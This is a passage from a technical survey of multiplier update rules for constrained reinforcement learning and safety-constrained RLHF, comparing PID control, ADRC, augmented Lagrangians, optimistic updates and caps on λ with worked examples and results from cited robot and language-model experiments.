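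Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, changed the integral itself. They first tried ordinary PID control and found that λ still oscillated. They observed that the integral grows too fast when the limit is tight and the initial policy unsafe, and replaced the sum with a weighted average:

$$I \leftarrow I + w(\Delta - I), \qquad 0 < w \le 1 .$$

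If the violation stays at 3, this average approaches 3, whereas the ordinary sum reaches 300 after 100 updates. The average also discounts old violations at a rate set by w.

The drawback is that a weighted average cannot hold λ at a positive value once the violation is zero. If the cost settles on the limit, the average decays to zero and takes λ with it. Training can then settle only where a continuing violation keeps λ up. In the linear model, that violation is

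$$g = \frac{\lambda^*}{K_P + K_I + 1/s}.$$

With λ\* = 1, s = 2 and gains that add up to 1, the model settles 0.67 above the limit. Larger gains reduce the excess but amplify noise. A developer could instead set the limit below the required one, but the right margin depends on λ\*, which nobody knows in advance.

The paper's pseudocode instead adds only the positive part of Δ − I. Followed literally, it would let the average rise but never fall. λ could then decrease only through the other two terms, so a single large violation would have a permanent effect.

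Zhang and colleagues tested their full algorithm on two Safety Gym tasks, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25. The algorithm earned the highest returns and had fewer violations during training than most alternatives. It also estimated costs differently and chose cautious actions during exploration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new integral.

### Later comparisons on simulated robots

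Other researchers have had mixed results with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, average reward was the same with both. Average cost was lower with PID (13.7 against 16.7), but the cost that 1% of episodes exceeded was higher (83 against 64).

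In a larger study, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared dual ascent and PID control on eight tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten random seeds. To find out what was achievable, they also trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the best return at each level of cost. Which method did better depended on the task and, within a task, on the cost limit.

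The shape of that return–cost curve may explain this. Its slope at the cost limit is λ\*, and the cost sensitivity s depends on how quickly the slope changes. Where the curve is almost straight, a small change in λ changes the cost a lot, so s is large and the loop oscillates easily. If the curve bends sharply, s is small and the proportional term may be unnecessary. Changing the limit moves training to a different part of the curve, so gains chosen for one limit may work badly at another.

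PID control did worst in a comparison by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (*CSPO*, 2026). They trained both methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds and 10 million simulation steps.

| Task | Return, dual ascent | Return, PID | Cost, dual ascent | Cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 | 6.4 | 22.0 | 25.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 | 6.2 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| PointButton | 9.1 | 1.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
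| CarButton | 0.5 | −1.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| Ant | 3134 | 3190 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6415 | 6417 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1841 | 2798 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 607 | 1579 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 64 | 67 | 30.5 | 24.7 |

In the first three navigation tasks, PID kept the cost close to the limit but earned less than a third of the return. Stooke and colleagues saw something similar when K_I was too high and λ kept changing, which prevented the robot from learning about reward. In the five locomotion tasks, where the limit applies to speed, PID matched or beat dual ascent. The paper's table of training parameters lists a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 for both methods but no proportional or derivative gain for PID. The poor navigation results may therefore reflect unsuitable gains, but the same controller can still succeed on one family of tasks and fail on another.

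CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, uses a proportional term with an adjustable gain. Its effective multiplier is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(0,g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where λ follows ordinary dual ascent, α lies between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient ∇g measures how strongly the average cost responds to the policy's parameters. When that response is steep, a small push is enough, so the correction is weaker. When it is flat, the correction is stronger. The term vanishes below the limit, so it speeds up the return to safety but does nothing to shorten an over-cautious phase.

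CSPO had the highest return among methods that met the limit in all four navigation tasks, including 23.8 in PointGoal. It needs one extra gradient calculation per iteration. The researchers used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, so CSPO still required some tuning. They caution that noisy cost gradients would make the scaling less reliable.

### A controller with a moving limit

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) was developed for machines whose behaviour is hard to model. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies it to the multiplier. The method treats all changes in the cost that λ does not explain, including those from reward learning and noise, as one unknown disturbance f. In simplified form, the cost x follows ẍ = f − λ. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but its final rule requires a minus.) An observer estimates f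 from recent costs, and the controller sets λ to cancel f.

The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a target r that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to d. The controller therefore starts with no error to correct, which also helps prevent integral windup during an initial violation that the policy cannot end quickly.

Substituting the disturbance estimate into the control law gives

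$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)(x-r) + (k_d+\omega)(\dot x-\dot r) + \omega k_p\!\int (x-r)\,dt - \ddot r ,$$

where k_p and k_d are control gains and ω sets how fast the observer adapts. The paper presents ADRC as a generalisation of PID control. But the formula is itself a PID rule, with gains k_p + ωk_d, k_d + ω and ωk_p, that follows a moving target. Once r has reached the limit, only the choice of gains distinguishes the two. What ADRC adds is the moving target and a method for choosing ω during training.

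Most of the reported results favour ADRC. On a simulated car-pushing task, PPO policies violated the limit in 68% of training with dual ascent, 62% with PID and 42% with ADRC. On RacecarGoal, a driving task, the figures were 81%, 72% and 47%, although the variation between runs was often 20 percentage points or more. With two other learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, ADRC improved on PID by only 2 to 4 points on RacecarGoal. Further tests on RacecarGoal with PPO changed one part of the method at a time.

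| Multiplier rule | Share of training in violation |
|---|---|
| Dual ascent | 84% |
| PID | 79% |
| ADRC, standard settings | 33% |
| ADRC, target tightened 2.5 times faster | 63% |
| ADRC, k_p ten times larger | 70% |
| ADRC, k_p ten times smaller | 20% |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65% |
| ADRC without ω | 54% |

Every version of ADRC beat PID, but results ranged from 20% to 70% depending on the settings, so ADRC is also sensitive to tuning. Removing the moving target raised the violation rate more than removing ω did. The moving target could be used in RLHF without the rest of the method, by setting d to the starting model's average cost and then gradually lowering d.

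The automatic choice of ω looks harder to transfer. It depends on the largest observed ratio between a change in the cost's acceleration and a change in the cost. When two batches have nearly equal average costs, the denominator is close to zero, and noise alone can produce a very large ratio. Since the method keeps the largest value, one such pair of batches could raise ω and therefore all three gains.

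### Feedback control in RLHF

RLHF has used a feedback-controlled penalty since its early days. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adjusted the KL coefficient β during some PPO runs to hold the model at a chosen distance from its starting point:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

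If the model has moved too far, e is positive and β rises. Each update can change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The limit on e also reduces windup, since a huge deviation adds no more to β than a moderate one.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space, but only the relative change in β at each update is proportional to the error. The logarithm of β accumulates past errors, as λ does in dual ascent, so this is an integral controller with the same kind of lag. It shows that a PPO run can work with a penalty that changes at every update, but it is not evidence about the damping term that Stooke and colleagues added. The KL divergence is also easier to control than harmfulness, because the training code calculates it from the two models' probabilities without a learned cost model.

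No published experiment appears to compare a PID multiplier with dual ascent in PPO fine-tuning of a language model while holding everything else constant. The case for a PID multiplier therefore rests on the linear model and the robot results. Adding one to Safe RLHF would require changing only the few lines that update λ. Safe RLHF already divides the loss by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues' algorithm does. Both also estimate reward and cost advantages separately, which lets λ change quickly without invalidating a combined value function.

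The most obvious difficulty is noise in the measured cost. In dual ascent, an error of 0.35 changes λ by 0.05 × 0.35, or 0.0175. With a proportional gain of 0.91, the same error immediately changes λ by 0.32. The table shows the standard deviation of the lasting random variation in the linear model when the measured cost has a standard error of 0.35.

| K_P | Variation in λ | Variation in true average cost |
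|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

At K_P = 0.91, λ varies more than four times as much as in dual ascent, yet the model's true average cost is just as steady. The policy closes only 5% of the gap at each update, so it responds to an average of many recent values of λ, and the stronger damping prevents noise from building up into long swings. Jitter in λ is therefore less harmful than it looks on a plot, at least while λ stays well above zero. Peng and colleagues' cost scores imply a standard error of 0.84, which would give λ a standard deviation of 0.77. If λ\* is 1, λ would then hit its floor of zero in about one update in ten, and those updates would train the model on helpfulness alone.

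Smoothing the proportional term reduces the jitter but also weakens the damping somewhat. If the coefficient of 0.95 is the weight on the old average, as is usual, the smoothed signal lags by 19 updates. In the worked example with K_P = 0.91, smoothing cuts the variation in λ from 0.32 to 0.10, but the peak violation rises from 0.54 to 0.77 and the cost then dips 0.09 below the limit. A gain of 0.25 without smoothing does about as well, so reducing the gain is the simpler choice in this case.

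The lag mattered less for the robots. The DoggoButton1 runs lasted about 3,000 iterations, judging by the batch size and the 40 million simulation steps, so 19 updates were less than 1% of training. The same lag would be 6% of a 300-step Safe RLHF run and almost a quarter of Han's 80 steps.

The derivative term suits language models even less. The difference between two batch averages, each with a standard error of 0.35, has a standard error of 0.49. Because the rule keeps only increases, noise alone gives the derivative an average of about 0.2 when the true cost is constant, and with K_D = 1 this is added to λ. The integral can fall to compensate, but if the limit is slack and the integral is already zero, the extra pressure towards caution remains. Taking the difference over 15 iterations does not remove this bias, though averaging the measurements first reduces it.

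The greatest risk is that the policy's response rate changes during training. A gain of η/a prevents oscillation at any cost sensitivity only if a has not changed since the developer measured it. As a model approaches universal refusal, a and s can both fall about 13-fold as compliance drops from 50% to 2%. In the worked example, the gain needed to prevent oscillation would then rise from 0.91 to about 12, and a standard error of 0.35 would cause jumps in λ of about 4. A proportional term can make such a collapse less likely by lowering λ as soon as the cost drops below the limit, but once the model has stopped producing full answers, no practical value of K_P restores the damping.

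## Augmented Lagrangians and optimistic updates

PID control changes the formula for λ but not the policy's objective. An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the violation to that objective, so the pressure towards caution changes as soon as the violation does. Optimistic updates replace the current gradient with a forecast of the next one. The three approaches share much of their mathematics, and PI control and the augmented Lagrangian can produce the same policy at every training step.

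### The quadratic penalty

For constrained RLHF, the augmented Lagrangian with penalty weight κ > 0 is

$$L_\kappa(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{1}{2\kappa}\Big(\max(0,\lambda+\kappa g)^2-\lambda^2\Big).$$

While λ + κg is positive, the last term equals −λg − ½κg², which is the ordinary Lagrangian term plus a quadratic penalty. Once the cost is more than λ/κ below the limit, the last term is constant and no longer pushes the policy towards caution. Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

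$$-\max(0,\lambda+\kappa g)\,\nabla g .$$

With the augmented Lagrangian, the policy trains as if the multiplier were max(0, λ + κg), where g is the cost minus the limit, instead of the λ used in the ordinary Lagrangian. With λ = 1 and κ = 0.5, this effective multiplier is 2 when the cost is 2 above the limit, 0.75 when the cost is 0.5 below it, and 0 when the cost is 2 or more below it.

The penalty weight κ has the same effect as the proportional gain K_P. In the linear lag model the two are identical, so the thresholds for K_P also apply to κ. The method still needs λ, because with a quadratic penalty alone the constraint would stay violated by about λ\*/κ.

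Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, derive the matching update for the stored multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda+\frac{\eta}{\kappa}\Big(\max(0,\lambda+\kappa g)-\lambda\Big),\qquad 0<\eta\le\kappa .$$

This is ordinary dual ascent while λ + κg is positive. Otherwise, λ shrinks by the fraction η/κ. Suppose λ = 1, κ = 1, η = 0.05 and the cost is 3 below the limit. The effective multiplier is zero, but the stored λ falls only to 0.95, whereas dual ascent would lower it to 0.85. The policy can become more helpful without penalty, and most of the pressure towards caution returns when the cost rises back to the limit.

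The classic version, the method of multipliers, sets η = κ and trains the policy almost to convergence before each dual update. In the linear model, each round then divides the error in λ by 1 + κs. With κ = 1 and s = 2, the error falls to a third of its size without changing sign. Plain dual ascent with a fully adapted policy multiplies the error by 1 − ηs, so λ overshoots whenever ηs exceeds 1. The classic version requires a long stretch of policy training in every round, and deep-learning versions usually take only one or a few policy steps.

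Stooke and colleagues compared the quadratic penalty with their proportional term and objected that the penalty adds an extra Hessian to the damping matrix of Platt and Barr's equations:

$$A_{\text{penalty}} = A+\kappa\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}+\kappa\,g\,\nabla^2 g .$$

The middle term supplies the damping. The last term can be negative, and it grows with κ at the same rate. The penalty and PI formulas differ only in what λ means. Under PI control, λ is the whole multiplier, including its proportional part K_P g, so the term λ∇²g in the matrix A already includes K_P g∇²g. In the penalty formula, λ is only the accumulated part. If λ means the whole multiplier in both formulas, the two damping matrices are the same.

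### Estimating the penalty from samples

The gradient of ½κg² is κg∇g, a product of two averages over the policy's answers. A batch of n independent answers gives an unbiased estimate of each average, but the product of the two estimates is biased, because an unusual sample affects both. If the policy gradient measures costs relative to their mean μ, the expected product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g\,\widehat{\nabla g}\big]=g\,\nabla g+\frac{1}{n}\nabla\mathrm{Var}(c).$$

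On average, the bias acts like an extra penalty of κ(c − μ)²/n on each answer, which discourages unusually safe answers as well as unusually harmful ones.

The cost scores that Peng and colleagues reported imply a standard deviation of about 9.5. With an effective multiplier of 1, the intended penalty for an answer one standard deviation from the mean would therefore be 9.5. With κ = 1, the bias would add 0.7 to that penalty in a batch of 128 answers, but 7.5 in a batch of 12. The bias therefore matters for small batches and for limits that apply to a small subset of prompts.

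PI control has the same bias if it calculates λ from the batch that then trains the policy, as in the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues. Their moving average reduces the bias by giving the newest batch a small weight. Estimating g for each answer from the answers to other prompts in the batch removes the bias without extra sampling. Neither method removes the noise in g, which κ amplifies just as K_P does.

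### Augmented Lagrangians on robots and language models

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a quadratic term of this kind to PPO in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and alternated between updating the policy and the multiplier. They report that the term damps oscillations in cost without changing the solution of the constrained problem, and they claim state-of-the-art results compared with a wide range of safe reinforcement learning methods. Safe RLHF, which Jiaming Ji also co-authored, has no quadratic term in its loss.

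*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* applies the idea to policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. It attributes the instability of alternating policy and multiplier updates to the Lagrangian being non-convex. The quadratic term makes the Lagrangian locally convex. This benefit is different from damping a lag, and it may matter for language models too, because their objective is also non-concave in the weights.

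*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) provides the closest evidence from language models. It uses supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, without PPO or sampling from the model during training. Each training example has its own limit and multiplier. In the safety experiment, the probability of a standard refusal had to exceed a threshold on each harmful prompt and stay below another threshold on each harmless one. Subject to these limits, training kept the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model.

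The method squares each example's violation before averaging, so its gradient contains no product of two averages, and an ordinary random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. Giving each example its own limit also rules out safety compensation.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama-7B model on about 12,000 safety examples and 1,000 long instruction-following examples. They used a Safe RLHF cost model to classify the fine-tuned model's answers to held-out prompts.

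| Constraint during training | Harmless answers | KL divergence from the helpful reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 71% | 1.9 |
| Average limit of −0.32 | 53% | 0.37 |
| Average limit of −0.24 | 78% | 5 |
| Limit on every example | 96% | 0.2 |
| Limits slightly relaxed | 77% | 0.12 |
| Limits relaxed further | 60% | 0.087 |

With a limit on every example, the model refused all harmful prompts in a separate test, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit or one of the baselines reduced the win rate by 9%. The relaxed versions let training exceed a limit but add a quadratic penalty for doing so, which is equivalent to penalising large multipliers.

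These results show the value of separate limits, but they do not isolate the effect of the quadratic term. Hounie and colleagues also report that the augmented Lagrangian outperformed the ordinary one in their tasks and that the results depended little on the penalty weight. This is encouraging, but their tasks used supervised training, which lacks two of the main sources of trouble in RLHF, noise from sampled answers and the difficulty of relearning answers the model has stopped producing.

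### Forecasting the next gradient

Optimistic updates stop the outward spiral in the bilinear game by extrapolating from the last two gradients. With x₋ and y₋ for the previous positions,

$$x'=x+\alpha\sigma(2y-y_-),\qquad y'=y-\alpha\sigma(2x-x_-).$$

The last update moved y by about −ασx, so 2y − y₋ is approximately y − ασx. Substituting this gives

$$x'\approx(1-\alpha^2\sigma^2)\,x+\alpha\sigma\,y .$$

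The new term, −α²σ²x, pulls x towards the saddle point, and the same happens to y. The exact solution shrinks at every update by the factor

$$|z|=\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(1+\sqrt{1-4\alpha^2\sigma^2}\Big)}\qquad\text{for }\alpha\sigma\le\tfrac12 .$$

With ασ = 0.1, optimistic updates bring the point 27% closer to the saddle point after one revolution, whereas plain updates leave it 37% further away. With ασ = 0.01, optimistic updates bring it 3% closer.

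Constrained training can apply optimism to λ alone, which leaves the policy's optimiser unchanged:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta g_t+\omega(g_t-g_{t-1})\big).$$

If the violation falls from 2 to 0.9 and ω = η, the two terms add up to −0.2η, so λ starts to fall while the model is still over the limit. In the bilinear game, optimism in y alone gives the same 27% improvement per revolution, as long as x then responds to the updated y. If the players move simultaneously, the point stays almost on a circle, drifting outward by about 0.3% per revolution.

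*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) shows that this rule is a PI controller with K_I = η and K_P = ω. The standard optimistic gradient method is the special case ω = η, and the generalised version allows ω to be chosen freely.

Setting the gains equal adds little damping when the policy responds slowly. In the worked example, where η = 0.05, each half-swing would be 30% as large as the one before, compared with 34% under plain dual ascent. The standard update extrapolates only one step ahead, but a policy with a response rate of 0.05 needs about 20 updates to adapt, so the gain that removes the oscillation at any cost sensitivity, η/a, is 20 times η. At η = 0.5, where plain dual ascent never settles, standard optimism reduces each half-swing to about 71% of the last, because a larger dual step also means a larger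 ω.

Sohrabi's team also proved that ordinary momentum has the opposite effect. With momentum m and step size η₀, its equivalent proportional gain is

$$K_P=-\frac{\eta_0\,m}{(1-m)^2},$$

which is negative for any positive m. At m = 0.9, this is −90η₀. Such an optimiser raises λ faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing, so a developer who gives λ the same momentum as the network's weights may make the oscillation worse.

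Sohrabi and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks, none with a language model. The first was to fit a linear classifier with hard constraints. They tuned every method, and only PI control reached the optimal multipliers. The second was to train an image classifier with the density of each layer limited to 30%. Dual ascent made the layers between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points sparser than required. PI control kept their densities between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Resetting λ to zero as soon as a constraint held also avoided the overshoot, but a noisy measurement could trigger a reset by mistake.

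A pure PI rule worked less well on the third task, a classifier with fairness constraints. The proportional term amplified noise in the constraints and made training unstable. Smoothing this term with a coefficient of 0.99 solved the problem and raised training accuracy from 89% under dual ascent to 92.4%, with the same final violation of about 1.7%. That much smoothing would be too slow for most RLHF runs, since the average would take about 100 updates to respond.

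### When optimism equals an augmented Lagrangian

A short calculation connects the two methods. Let Λ be the effective multiplier λ + κg, and consider a constraint that must hold with equality, so that λ has no floor at zero. The augmented method updates the policy with Λ_t and then adds ηg_{t+1} to λ, so

$$\Lambda_{t+1}=\Lambda_t+\eta g_{t+1}+\kappa(g_{t+1}-g_t).$$

This is the optimistic rule with ω = κ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods then produce exactly the same sequence of models, under the following conditions:

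- The coefficients ω and κ are equal and constant.
- The optimistic run starts its multiplier at λ₀ + (κ − η)g₀, where λ₀ and g₀ are the starting multiplier and violation of the augmented run.
- The augmented method updates the model before the multiplier, and the optimistic method does the reverse.
- Both take one first-order step on the model per multiplier update. The optimiser can be Adam, since it receives the same gradients in both cases.

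For an inequality such as a harmfulness limit, the two methods no longer produce the same models, because they apply the floor at zero in different places. But suppose that at a solution every limit is either slack with a zero multiplier or binding with a positive one. Then, with ω = κ and the same step sizes, one method still converges to that solution from nearby starting points if and only if the other does. The augmented method can be slower, because its stored multiplier shrinks by only a fraction η/κ per update when a limit is slack.

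The equivalence lets Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien apply older results to PI control. With a large enough ω and small enough step sizes, PI control converges locally to every strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions, including some that plain dual ascent cannot reach. The oscillation disappears when ω is above a finite threshold. However, neural networks rarely have strict local solutions, because many changes to the weights leave the answers unchanged.

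A very large ω also makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the cost responds much more sharply in some directions than in others. In the lag model's worked example, a gain above about 19.5 makes the policy jump back and forth across the limit by growing amounts. A tenfold increase in the cost sensitivity would lower that bound to about 2.

PPO breaks one of the conditions because it takes several gradient steps on each batch. PI control keeps λ fixed during those steps, whereas a full augmented Lagrangian recalculates the violation after each one. The two methods are then equivalent only for the first step, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in this case. The difference matters more when one batch moves the policy further. In the worked example, the violation changes by at most 0.1 between dual updates, so recalculating it would change the effective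 multiplier by at most 0.1κ. The gap would be much larger if the policy trained for hundreds of steps at each value of λ.

### Optimistic primal-dual training for RLHF

Li and colleagues apply optimism to both the policy and λ. Their method keeps an actual policy π̂ and multiplier λ̂, along with predictions π and λ. Each iteration makes four updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_t&=\arg\max_\pi\; L(\pi,\lambda_{t-1})-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi_t)\\
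\lambda_t&=\max\big(0,\hat\lambda_t+\eta\,g(\pi_{t-1})\big)\\
\hat\pi_{t+1}&=\arg\max_\pi\; L(\pi,\lambda_t)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi_t)\\
\hat\lambda_{t+1}&=\max\big(0,\hat\lambda_t+\eta\,g(\pi_t)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines predict the next policy and multiplier, using the previous predictions. The last two take the actual step from the same starting point, using the new predictions. The coefficient τ keeps each policy close to the current one and is separate from the KL coefficient β. For a neural network, the method replaces the exact maximisations with natural-gradient steps. It computes gradients only at the actual policy, but it needs answers from the predicted policy to measure g(π_t).

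The convergence theorem rests on three assumptions:

- At least one policy lies strictly inside the limit by some fixed margin (Slater's condition).
- All reward and cost scores are bounded in size by a constant R_max.
- The reference policy gives every possible answer a probability of at least some p_min > 0.

With suitable step sizes, the last iterate then approaches the saddle point geometrically:

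$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi_t)\big]+(\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t)^2\le C\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

This guarantee covers the final policy itself.

The paper suggests small step sizes. For one limit they include τ = 3R_max, and each policy step closes a fraction β/(β + τ) of the gap to the best policy for the current λ. One model that Peng and colleagues scored had an average cost of −12.5, so R_max would have to be at least 12.5 and τ at least 37.5. With β = 0.1, each step would close at most 0.27% of the gap. Even if λ were already correct, 300 iterations would close only about 55% of it. Larger steps may also work, but the suggested values would be slow for a run as short as Safe RLHF's.

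For a neural network, a second result adds a residual error to the bound. The inexactness of the updates and p_min determine the size of this error before the bound multiplies it, over a long run, by 2/(1 − ρ). That factor is about 667 at ρ = 0.997, so slow convergence also weakens the guarantee about where training ends. The result also requires that log-probabilities change smoothly with the weights and that some network within the allowed range strictly satisfies the limit. These conditions do not ensure that a saddle point exists.

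### Testing the bilinear explanation

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a toy RLHF problem that, unlike the bilinear game, includes a KL penalty. The problem has one prompt with two answers. The first has reward 1 and cost 0.7, and the second has reward 0 and cost −0.3. The average cost must not exceed zero. The reference policy chooses the first answer 30% of the time. This policy meets the cost limit exactly and is also the optimum. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes equal to 0.6, their optimistic method converged, while the standard one kept oscillating.

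The linear lag model explains this failure without the bilinear game. The two answers tie at λ\* = 1. The variance of the cost is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the cost sensitivity is s = 0.21/0.05 = 4.2. The policy response rate is a = 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Simultaneous updates make the swings grow whenever ηs exceeds 1, and here η = 0.6 gives ηs = 2.52. The model also predicts how other update rules behave near the saddle point.

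| Update rule | η | Change in the size of the swings per update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, simultaneous | 0.6 | +2.3% |
| Plain, simultaneous | 0.1 | −0.9% |
| Plain, policy first, then λ from new answers | 0.6 | −1.5% |
| Optimism in λ only, simultaneous | 0.6 | −1.3% |
| All four optimistic updates | 0.6 | −5.8% |

The KL penalty damps the oscillations here, but the dual step is two and a half times the largest that this damping can stabilise. Plain updates would converge with η below 0.24, or at η = 0.6 if each dual update used answers from the new policy. The failing run therefore presumably used simultaneous updates, as the bilinear example does. The toy problem suggests that optimism allows larger steps and damps the swings faster, but it does not show that KL-regularised training needs optimism to converge. Each iteration of the full method also requires two policy updates.

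The paper's language-model experiment uses a simpler method than the one in the theorem. The researchers trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with PPO on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They applied optimism only to the multiplier, replacing the gradient for log λ with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is the gradient of the dual objective. The policy update was ordinary PPO, so the last-iterate theorem does not cover these runs.

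The dual step was 0.5, 12 to 50 times the values in Safe RLHF. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. In their plots, the optimistic run met the safety limit with competitive reward, while the standard run ended with worse safety. The optimistic model also had better average reward and safety scores in the final evaluation. They report no numbers for these comparisons. The final scores come from learned reward and safety models, with no human ratings and no measure of over-refusal.

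This experiment is direct evidence that a PI-like multiplier can help PPO fine-tuning of a language model when the dual step is very large, but it does not show an advantage over dual ascent with a well-chosen step. The lag model predicts a much smaller benefit at such a step, because the optimistic correction shrinks with the dual step. A fair comparison would tune η separately for each method and vary ω independently of η.

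## Caps and bounded multipliers

Optimistic updates and augmented Lagrangians change λ earlier, but neither limits how high it can go. The standard dual update, as Li and colleagues describe it, keeps λ from going below zero and sets no upper limit. A cap adds one:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \lambda+\eta g)\big).$$

After each update, the training code projects λ onto the interval from 0 to λ_max, setting any value outside the interval to the nearest endpoint.

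### What a cap cuts off

While λ is below λ_max, training runs as it would without a cap. In the worked example of the lag model (a = 0.05, s = 2, η = 0.05, λ\* = 1), λ rises from 0 to a peak of 1.34, so any cap above 1.34 has no effect. A cap of 1.2 takes effect at update 35, while the cost is still above the limit. λ then stays at 1.2 until the cost falls below the limit at update 51. From there, λ decreases from 1.2 instead of from 1.34.

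| Cap | Peak violation | Furthest below the limit afterwards | Where the cost settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.32 | on the limit |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.19 | on the limit |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.09 | on the limit |
| 1.0 | 0.94 | never below | on the limit |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | never below | 0.4 above the limit |

None of these caps reduces the peak violation, which occurs at update 18, when λ is only 0.54. They shorten the swing into over-caution. The depth of that swing is about 0.94 times the gap between λ\* and λ's peak.

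A cap is more effective against windup. In the earlier example, a long violation left λ at 15, and it took about 93 updates to return to 1. With a cap of 2, λ stops rising after 14 updates and later returns to 1 in about 7.

This works only if the code caps the stored value of λ. If it caps only the copy used in the policy's loss, the stored value still climbs to 15, and the loss keeps using a multiplier of 2 for another 87 updates after the violation ends. In a PID controller, the accumulated term needs its own cap for the same reason.

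A cap also bounds the policy's step, because the gradient of the Lagrangian contains λ times the gradient of the cost. At λ = 15, an answer whose cost is 2 higher than another's loses 30 points of net score, enough to outweigh most differences in helpfulness. With λ capped at 2, it loses at most 4 points. The cap is especially useful with Safe RLHF's logarithmic update, in which a single cost measurement 3 below the limit can drop λ from 50 to 0.12. If a cap had held λ at 5, the same measurement would lower it only to 2.7.

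### A cap below the optimal multiplier

If λ_max is below λ\*, training cannot bring the average cost down to the limit. Suppose s = 2, λ\* = 3 and λ_max = 2. A policy that has fully adapted to λ = 2 has an average cost s(λ\* − λ_max) = 2 units above the limit. The violation would raise λ further, but the cap holds it at 2, so the excess remains however long training runs.

For a given policy, the highest penalty that a capped multiplier can impose is

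$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le\lambda_{\max}} \lambda g = \lambda_{\max}\max(0,g).$$

A cap turns the limit on harm into a penalty of λ_max per unit of violation. If one more unit of harm increases reward by more than λ_max, the best policy exceeds the limit. Without a cap, the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the violation lasts.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* shows that the cap does not change the problem's optimal value if some policy lies strictly inside the limit and the interval contains an optimal multiplier. Like the existence of a saddle point, this result depends on a duality argument that may fail for a neural network's weights.

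The distance of a cap below λ\* is a poor guide to the size of the resulting violation, because s varies. In the frozen Llama model of Chittepu and colleagues, a limit of −3.75 required λ\* = 0.266. A cap 0.2 lower, at λ = 0.066, would leave the average cost at −3.641, a violation of 0.11. A limit of −4.50 required λ\* = 17.4. A cap 15.7 lower, at λ = 1.66, would leave the average cost at −4.376, a violation of 0.12.

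### Choosing a cap and reading a multiplier that rests on it

In the worked example, a cap 0.2 above λ\* lets the cost dip temporarily to 0.19 below the limit, while a cap 0.2 below λ\* keeps the cost permanently 0.4 above it. A cap set exactly at λ\* would also be slightly too low in practice, because noisy cost estimates could then push λ down but not up, which would leave the average cost a little above the limit.

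λ\* depends on the cost limit, the scales of the reward and cost models, the KL coefficient, the prompts and the starting model, so a cap that worked in one run may be far too low in the next.

A developer can sometimes calculate an upper bound. Let J(π) be a policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty, and let π̄ be a cautious policy whose average cost is m below the limit. At the saddle point, π\* has at least as high a Lagrangian as π̄, and complementary slackness makes its Lagrangian equal to J(π\*). Therefore J(π\*) ≥ J(π̄) + λ\*m, and

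$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi)}{m}.$$

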